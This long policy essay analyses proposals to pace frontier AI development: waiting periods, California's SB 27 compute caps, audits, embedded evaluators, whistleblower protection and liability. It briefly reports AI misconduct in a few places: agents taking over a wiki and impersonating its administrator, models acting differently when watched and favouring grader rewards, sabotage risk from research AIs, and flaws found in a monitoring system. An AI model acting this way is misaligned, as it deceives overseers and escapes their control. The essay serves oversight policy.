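In an essay of November 30, Amodei outlined a law that would require companies at or near the frontier, after training a significantly more capable model, to wait before using it to improve the next one. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

A separate rule, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, would set capability thresholds. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises it as blocking the training or deployment of models that lack matching gains in safety and security. The waiting period is easier to apply because it lasts a fixed number of days and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. A threshold could delay a model for a day or for years, depending on what the assessors conclude. The outline also includes risk assessments, mandatory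 testing and evaluators embedded in the companies.

Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. On December 7 he told a critic that Anthropic would support all five elements of the outline, and said he would work for binding state and federal rules, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reported.

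Anthropic has started with its own shorter wait of 14 days. During that time after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. Amodei says the wait may get longer, but describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times saw the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors.

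The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January. In the meantime, the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "A six-week delay is very substantial." That is fair, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But unlike this one-time delay, a waiting period applies to every new model, so three 14-day waits would add up to the same six weeks if each held up the next model by its full length.

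### What a wait adds to each cycle

Suppose work on the next model stops during the wait, so each cycle from one model to the next lengthens by the full wait. The table uses Anthropic's 14 days and the midpoint of Amodei's range, 75 days.

| Cycle without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days (12% longer) | 195 days (63% longer) |
| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 105 days (250% longer) |

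A fixed waiting period matters most when AI is building new models fastest. Suppose each model halves the time the next one takes, starting from 120 days. Ten models would take about 240 days, and so would a hundred, because the later ones take almost no time. With a 14-day wait after each model, ten would take about 380 days, and with a 75-day wait, about 990. A 75-day wait would allow fewer than five generations a year, however good AI becomes at research.

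In practice, research would continue during the wait, because the company could use its previous model. Suppose the new model does research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor. During a 75-day wait, the predecessor does work that would take the new model 50 days, so the wait delays research by only 25 days. That lengthens a 120-day cycle by 21%, instead of the 63% it would be if research stopped. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 4% instead of 12%. In general, if the new model is *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days adds *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days, so the delay is greater when each model is a larger improvement on the last.

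The formula fails when the wait is longer than the time needed to build the next model. If the new model could build its successor in 30 days, its predecessor could do so in 45, before a 75-day wait was over. The wait then makes the first cycle 50% longer instead of 250%. Later cycles are delayed more, because the model doing the research is two or more generations behind the newest one. A company with many overlapping projects would in effect have to use research models that are at least 75 days old.

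Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of a waiting period using a model of AI takeoff from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In this model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei (2026) hoped for in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. They were short because research continued during the wait with an AI model only slightly behind the newest. The exact figures depend on the takeoff model, but any company that keeps using its previous AI model will shorten the delay in the same way.

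### The two limits in California's SB 27

On December 7, California state senator Josh Becker and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a bill called the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27 (White (2026), *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). The bill would impose a compute cap and a deployment lag from April 1, 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the AI Futures Project, explain how both work in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

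The limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting computing power and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The cap limits the share of the developer's computing power that goes to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The waiting period applies to models above the same 10²⁵ threshold and starts from the developer's last change to a model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may train and evaluate the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research or improve its training methods.

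The bill doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the lag, so nobody can say how much it would slow development. Lifland and colleagues think it might gain about a year, though they call that estimate quite optimistic. From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of progress in other ways, or set a minimum share of computing power for safety.

A rough calculation shows how much a cap might slow software progress. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable. Capping that share at 15% would leave less than a quarter of the compute for this work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If labour stayed the same,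 progress would fall to 52% of its previous rate. If AI agents did all the labour on the same capped chips, progress would fall to 23%.

The cap wouldn't stop the loop from speeding up, however, because the company could keep buying chips. If its total computing power doubled every six months, its research compute would return to its old level after about 13 months. The cap would thus keep research compute about a year behind where it would otherwise have been. This is close to Larsen and Dean's (2026) rough estimate, in a blog version of their proposal, that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by one year.

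Compute caps look even better if more of the recent acceleration came from computing power than from AI labour. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli objects that a company with faster researchers will buy more computing power to test their ideas and, accounting for this, estimates AI's share at below half.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

SB 27's two limits resemble proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes four rules that the US government could impose on companies. It calls them tentative, since they came from less than a week's work.

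| Option | Proposed rule | What an auditor would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all computing power to serve customers | Whether any research is running |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its chips |
| Older models for research | Only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier may automate AI research | Which model does the research |
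| Risk ceiling | For example, less than a 1% existential risk per month | Whether an estimate of the risk is sound |

The floors act as a strict compute cap, since they leave at most 5% of compute for everything else. The nine-month lag is longer than Amodei's wait of two to three months. The lag would also delay when an AI system doing the research becomes capable enough to sabotage that research or to train its successor to share its own goals.

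The group would start with the simplest rule and work towards the risk ceiling, which it considers best if assessors can judge risk well. A ceiling rewards a company for finding a safer way to develop AI, whereas a floor restrains safe and dangerous research alike. But a ceiling depends most on subjective judgement, so a malicious or incompetent government could do more damage with it.

In August the group recommended choosing either the compute floors or the older models. In a November post, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the forum users elifland and romeo (2026) preferred combining a cap with a lag if politics allowed. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, when AI does most of the research and each new model speeds it up.

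### What counts as a model, as research and as safety

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means in practice, and that it is much easier to endorse than to turn into a sound rule. The first difficulty with waiting periods and compute caps is defining them.

SB 27 treats any change to a model's weights as creating a new model. Even a minor update then restarts the lag, so a developer has reason to freeze one version for its researchers and send updates only to customers. Amodei's version applies only to a significantly more capable model. That avoids penalising minor updates, but it requires an agreed test of capability, and a developer could approach the same level of capability through a series of small updates.

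A size threshold is easier to measure, but it goes out of date as training methods improve and smaller models can do what once took a large one. Lifland and colleagues think a new model trained with just under 10²⁵ calculations can probably already outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. They want to remove or revise the exemption, because otherwise a developer could do its research with small models and escape much of the bill.

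Research compute is no easier to define. A chip that answers a customer's question is serving the customer, but the developer may later train a model on the answer. Dean and Larsen propose counting any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. SB 27 lets each developer choose how to measure its calculations, which gives developers an incentive to pick the method that yields the lowest research share. It also lets smaller companies do AI research with a frontier developer's newest model, and their results may reach that developer.

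Safety work needs an exemption, because slowing down is meant to let safety catch up. But the same experiment can advance both safety and capabilities, and a developer knows its intentions better than an auditor does. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring developers to publish nearly all code and results from the computing power set aside for safety. A developer would then gain little by passing off a valuable advance as safety work, because its rivals could read it, and auditors would not have to judge motives. One drawback is that foreign rivals could read the results too.

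A waiting period seems to need less measurement than a cap, but Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a developer could run a forbidden model on unmonitored chips. Either rule therefore needs a full account of where the computing power goes. Dean and Larsen would have companies log every job, publish the totals about every two weeks, and describe a random sample of the projects they classed as something other than capabilities research. An outside auditor would verify the figures.

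They consider this basic system too weak to withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a developer under a 15% cap might be using 21% for research, 40% more than the law allows.

SB 27 wouldn't require independent verification until October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research spends about $2.7 million a day, so it might treat a daily fine of $1 million as an ordinary business expense. A low chance of detection would weaken the deterrent further.

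### How a domestic limit can raise global risk

A limit on American developers doesn't bind their foreign rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), is mainly about an agreement between two rival powers, but it also examines what happens when one country slows down alone.

In Gan's model, a leader that races takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. It has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe during that time. The risk grows with the AI's capability and the speed of progress, and shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. A foreign follower starts six months behind. It gets 81% of its initial progress from advances that spread from the leader, and learns about safety half as fast.

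If the follower is left out, a monthly risk ceiling cuts the leader's own chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a rule that research must use older models cuts it to 68%. When the follower is racing, both rules increase the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world:

| Leader's policy | Total risk | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Total risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
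| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Compute floors (5% research, 25% safety) | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Safety share raised to 25%, research unchanged | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |

The risk ceiling and the lag slow the leader mainly towards the end, when the models are most capable. The follower, which no rule restrains, then nearly catches up. Two highly capable programs run side by side for months, and the follower has done less safety research. The leader stays ahead in both cases, so keeping the lead isn't enough to keep the world safe.

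Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period, including the early months when models are less dangerous. They also raise the leader's safety share from 5% to 25%, which matters more than the delay. Cutting research to 2.5% while leaving safety at 5% gives a total risk of 57%, the same as raising safety to 25% without slowing research. Slowing research too much raises total risk. With 25% for safety but only 0.85% for research, barely enough for the leader to stay ahead, total risk is 67%, nearly all of it from the follower.

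The finding that domestic rules can backfire depends on the assumption, used in the first three columns of figures, that the danger ends as soon as either country finishes, for instance because the winner can stop the other's program. Under that assumption, a slower leader prolongs the danger from both countries. If both carry on to the end, the lag lowers total risk slightly and the ceiling makes almost no difference. The compute floors have the lowest risk in the table either way. Gan's inputs are illustrative, and some are taken from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the comparison between rules is more useful than the percentages. For a bill like SB 27, that comparison suggests relying more on the cap than on the lag while a foreign rival is racing.

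A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models where the computing power for safety should come from, assuming no foreign rival. In the model, taking it from customers, with more taken early on, cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. A government that feared losing the lead could therefore begin by requiring developers to set aside a minimum amount of computing power for safety, taken from what they use to serve customers.

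### Barring only the leader

In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2026) proposed a rule that would apply to one company at a time. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier by definition wouldn't advance, and that no company would build up a dangerous advantage. Howard would rather open self-improving AI to as many people as possible than slow it down. The proposal was meant as a challenge to companies, above all Anthropic, that call for a slowdown while using the best model themselves.

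The rule would do more to equalise the race than to slow it. Suppose company A's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and company B's scores 90. The rule lets B, but not A, use A's model for research, so B catches up and reaches 105. This moves the frontier, and the ban now applies to B. Meanwhile, A can continue its research with its second-best model, as it could during a waiting period. The frontier would stay still only if no follower ever overtook the leader.

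Howard's rule reduces the reward for being slightly ahead, and that reward drives the race in most of the models. But the rule gives the leader a reason to keep its best model secret, or to hold back just enough to rank second. It also violates the leader's participation constraint, because the leader gives its rivals a research tool that it can't use. SB 27 has a mild version of the same asymmetry, because smaller companies may do research with a model while its developer has to wait. Lifland and colleagues treat this as a loophole, whereas Howard's rule is meant to widen access.

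### Capture, the lead and the calendar

The thresholds in SB 27 exempt any company that spends less than $1 billion a year on frontier research, which partly addresses the criticism that such rules invite regulatory capture. A waiting period also mainly affects companies that have a new frontier model to delay. A percentage cap is more vulnerable to the criticism, because a large company with many customers can meet a 15% cap by serving them, while a well-funded newcomer with no product uses nearly all its computing power for research and would exceed the cap immediately.

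How federal law treats state law is another test of the companies' motives, because a weak federal law that blocked stricter state laws would suit them. Amodei says that federal rules should mainly be a floor that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. But Amodei has admitted that an earlier Anthropic draft of federal legislation, which leaked, was too broad in overriding state law. The question matters for SB 27 because a bipartisan draft in Congress would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

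A second worry is that the United States would lose its lead to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the work, computing power increasingly provides researchers as well as experiments. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate or steal from. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. These replies support a limited slowdown but not an indefinite one, and they depend on export controls that continue to hold.

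The opposite complaint is that the limits are too weak and too late. The SB 27 analysis includes its writers' median forecasts for when an AI system will outperform human AI researchers. The earliest is May 2027, a month after the bill's limits would begin, and the rest are later that year. Gould and Bostock estimate that a wait of 14 days, or even 60, would gain only a few months. Amodei answers that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

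Lawmakers can lengthen a waiting period or lower a compute cap far more quickly than they can set up the measurements needed to enforce it. A developer that already logs its computing power and admits auditors could move from a 14-day wait to a 90-day one without new monitoring systems. This is a reason to start measuring before anyone agrees on how long the wait should be or where to set the cap. SB 27 as introduced does the reverse. Its limits would take effect in April 2027, and independent checks would begin a year and a half later.

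## Getting companies to reveal what they know about their models

Waiting periods, compute caps and pause agreements all depend on facts that the companies hold. By the time a regulator sees a model, its developer has tested it, read its logs and often used it internally for months. The developer also has a reason not to report a dangerous capability, because doing so can delay a release or require the company to pay for stronger security.

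A company can slant a disclosure without lying. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's conditional promises to delay begin to apply roughly when AI doubles the pace of progress.

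### How often to audit

Suppose a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model. Concealing it is worth 10 to the company, because the model can then go on sale on time. If an auditor discovers the flaw, the company loses that gain and pays a penalty of 90. If an audit happens with probability *p* and always finds concealment, the company's expected payoff from concealing is 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, or 10 − 100*p*. This is negative when *p* is above 0.1, so the regulator can deter concealment by auditing just over 10% of the time.

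Real audits miss things. If an audit finds concealment with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 10 − 100*pq*, and *p* has to exceed 0.1/*q*:

| Chance that an audit finds the flaw | Audit probability needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | above 10% |
| 50% | above 20% |
| 25% | above 40% |
| 10% or less | no probability is high enough |

False alarms raise the required audit probability further. If auditors find half of all concealed flaws but also wrongly accuse one honest company in ten, it rises from 20% to about 24%, because honest companies also risk being penalized. An honest company then expects to lose about 2 to mistaken penalties, which gives it a reason to oppose the scheme.

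A larger penalty would make fewer audits necessary. With a penalty of 990, a company would need to face only a one-in-a-hundred chance of a perfect audit. But no company can pay more than it is worth, and a government may hesitate to ruin a company whose models its own agencies use.

Random audits work better than announced ones, because a company that knows the date can hide problems beforehand. The regulator also has to commit to carrying them out. If the penalty deters everyone, the audits find nothing, and a regulator short of money will be tempted to skip them, which gives companies a reason to conceal information again. A law could prevent this by requiring a fixed number of audits, with the companies chosen at random.

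### Making it pay to own up

A regulator can also reduce the fine for companies that report their own flaws. Suppose a company that conceals a flaw has a 20% chance of being caught and expects to lose 10 by concealing it. The company will report the flaw if the fine for a reported flaw is below 10. If reporting brought the full penalty of 90, it would do better to stay quiet. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that such a discount need not make companies more careless. The regulator has to set the reduced fine close to what a company would expect to lose by concealment, so that having a flaw costs about as much as before.

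The US Environmental Protection Agency has encouraged self-reporting since 1995 by waiving much of the fine for companies that find violations themselves, report them promptly and fix them. But leniency can't replace audits. If a hidden flaw has a 10% chance of being discovered, and the expected fine only cancels out what the company gains by hiding it, then even a small fine for reporting the flaw would make hiding it the better choice.

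Employees can make discovery of a flaw far more likely than auditors can. If 20 people know about a flaw and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. But each may wait for somebody else to take the risk. Protection from dismissal reduces the risk of going first, and a reward can compensate for the risk that remains. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million. Paying only for proven breaches discourages false accusations, but it offers nothing to an employee worried about a danger that no rule forbids, and many of the dangers of frontier AI are of this kind.

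### What California and the European Union require

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53 in 2025 because the risks were still unclear. Detailed safety rules might have missed the real risks, whereas disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules later. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to require outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and to let the government block a release.

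California's SB 53 places its strictest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

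The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, which is closer to a real audit.

The two laws differ greatly in their penalties. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the AI Act allows up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Suppose concealment is worth $100 million to a company with a turnover of $50 billion, and the company loses this gain if the authorities find out. A single maximum fine in California would deter concealment only if the chance of discovery exceeded 99%. The maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, which would deter concealment if the chance of discovery were just over 6%.

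The definition of an incident matters as much as the fine. SB 53's definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase such a risk. Moody (2026) described how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did. The agents impersonated the wiki's administrator but injured nobody, so the company's lawyers could argue that SB 53 required no report. A regulator would want to know about such near misses because it can learn from them before anyone is harmed.

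SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, as does the EU's AI Act, but neither law offers them a reward. Under SB 53, employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, without retaliation. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act. Those rules also cover contractors and, in some circumstances, disclosure to the public.

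### Evaluators inside the companies

A company chooses what to include in its own disclosures, but an evaluator embedded in the company can look for problems directly. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The White House Accord later that month also called for outside auditors or evaluators.

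Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and testing the model alone cannot check these.

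Anthropic began first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team employee-like access and that the team would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions of some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

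METR's heavily redacted November study of Anthropic's research pace shows how much the wording of such terms matters. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if a seller can prove its claims, and buyers know that it has the facts, buyers will treat silence as bad news. Every seller except the worst then has a reason to disclose. Redactions weaken this pressure because readers can't tell whether they hide a trade secret or an embarrassing result. An evaluator with the right to read the redacted text can at least tell readers whether the conclusion depends on it.

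OpenAI followed on November 16 with four outside organisations, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, to investigate whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
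- Transluce has six weeks on site to review the company's own tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats "meta-transparency", Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell the public that OpenAI declined.

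These terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from the promise, and said Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. Many safety researchers had similar concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). As in the audit example, an evaluator with limited access may be very good at finding problems where the company lets it look, but it cannot find them elsewhere. A regulator relying on the evaluator would have to know how much of the company the evaluator could see.

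### Who pays, and who can close the door

An evaluator that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please that company. The best evidence on how to change this comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired their own environmental auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system did this much less often, and the plants reduced their pollution.

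METR has solved part of this problem by refusing the companies' money. Its funding comes mainly from donations, plus a small income from a contract with the European AI Office, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does use large amounts of free computing from the companies through access to their models. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is a harder case because it formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to its corporate clients, which gives it a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

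An evaluator that takes no money still needs the company to invite it back. METR discusses this openly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to private information, and had no right to approve the final report. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot without the public finding out. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships influenced this design and made METR slower to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which a regulator would find useful when deciding whom to audit.

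Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and by METR's own account some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic, and the comparison with bank supervisors is misleading here because a bank can't remove its supervisors. But the access still has some value. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, which it could do only because it had read the private report.

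Amodei's proposal to require embedded evaluators by law would make it harder for companies to remove them. If a public body also assigned the evaluators and paid them from a levy on all frontier developers, as in Gujarat, companies would be less able to choose friendly ones.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from talking with company staff, who know where the problems are. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

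*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called the violations a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate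 interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policy and what the researchers shared. Companies need to protect their secrets, and a well-meaning safety researcher could break a reasonable rule. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". An employee who doesn't know exactly what the policy forbids, and who could be fired for breaking it, will tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

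SB 53 would probably not have protected the conversations with METR, because an outside evaluator is neither a public authority nor part of the company. OpenAI's November agreements include rules on discussions with employees, but the requirement that OpenAI confirm what employees say governs what evaluators may publish. Staff need assurance about what they may say, so the company could give them a written list of subjects they may discuss with evaluators. Lawmakers could also extend SB 53's protections to disclosures made to accredited evaluators.

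### Tests that miss the danger

Even an evaluator with full access and a secure income needs to know how to measure the danger. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification and auditing is premature. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

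Tests may become less effective as models change. If a test catches half of all concealed flaws in one generation of models but only a tenth in the next, the audit probability needed in the earlier example rises from 20% to more than any regulator can provide. A law should therefore not name particular tests. It could require companies to state what they believe about a model's safety and let evaluators choose how to challenge those claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar design.

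Apollo and OpenAI found in joint work that models can also behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight, and that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what the user asked for. A good test result may therefore mislead the company as well as the regulator, and penalties for concealment can't make a company reveal what it doesn't know. Evaluators can also study records of how models behave in ordinary internal use, but those records have gaps too. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities.

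A law that punishes only the concealment of known flaws can even discourage a company from looking for them. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and a thorough search costs 1. If the company finds a flaw, it has to report it and loses the 10 it would have gained from an on-time release. Searching therefore costs 4 on average, while not searching costs nothing, so the company will prefer not to search.

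The law can reverse this by applying the penalty to any serious flaw that an outsider finds first, whether or not the company knew about it. With a 20% chance of discovery and a total loss of 100, a company that doesn't search has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.2 × 100, or 6, so it does better to search. The rule would also punish companies that searched hard and missed something, which is a reason to reduce the penalty for those that can document a serious search. A company that looks harder will report more problems than one that barely looks, so regulators should be more likely to audit a frontier developer that reports none.

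## Liability, insurance and charges for risk

Audits and fines can stop a company from hiding a dangerous flaw, but a company that openly takes a risk with a new model may owe nothing unless somebody gets hurt. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging whoever causes a harm an amount equal to its cost to others, which is now the standard remedy for externalities. Courts can impose this charge after an accident by awarding damages, while insurers can impose it beforehand through premiums and governments through taxes.

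### The limit set by a company's assets

Suppose an early release would earn a company $2 billion but add a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the gain. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would wait. But a company with only $100 billion to lose can pay no more than that, and its victims bear the other $900 billion. Its expected cost is $1 billion, half the gain, so it releases the model. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the full damages judgment-proof.

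Liability would deter this release only if the company had more than $200 billion at stake. Some developers do: Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, put the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions each. But the damages from a larger catastrophe could exceed even those assets, and a rich company can limit its losses by putting a risky project into a subsidiary that owns very little.

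The victims also have to win in court. American law usually requires them to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Reasonable care doesn't include declining to build the model. If the victims had an even chance of winning, the company's expected cost would fall to $500 million. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, which would remove this discount. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts could apply strict liability by treating the development of unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity.

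### Damages for near misses

Strict liability doesn't help with harm too large for any company to pay for. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that when a smaller accident happens, courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused.

In the example, the $900 billion that the company cannot pay has an expected cost of $9 billion. Suppose the release also carries a 10% chance of a smaller accident with the same cause, which does $100 million in harm. If the court adds $90 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the expected punitive damages are $9 billion. The company already faced $1 billion in expected damages, so it now takes the full $10 billion into account.

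The scheme depends on near misses being reasonably common. If the chance of the smaller accident were below 1%, even the prospect of losing everything it owns would not deter the company from the release. Weil accepts that the framework would work poorly if developers expect few near misses. Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore base the damages on how much the precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, which would be hard for a court to estimate.

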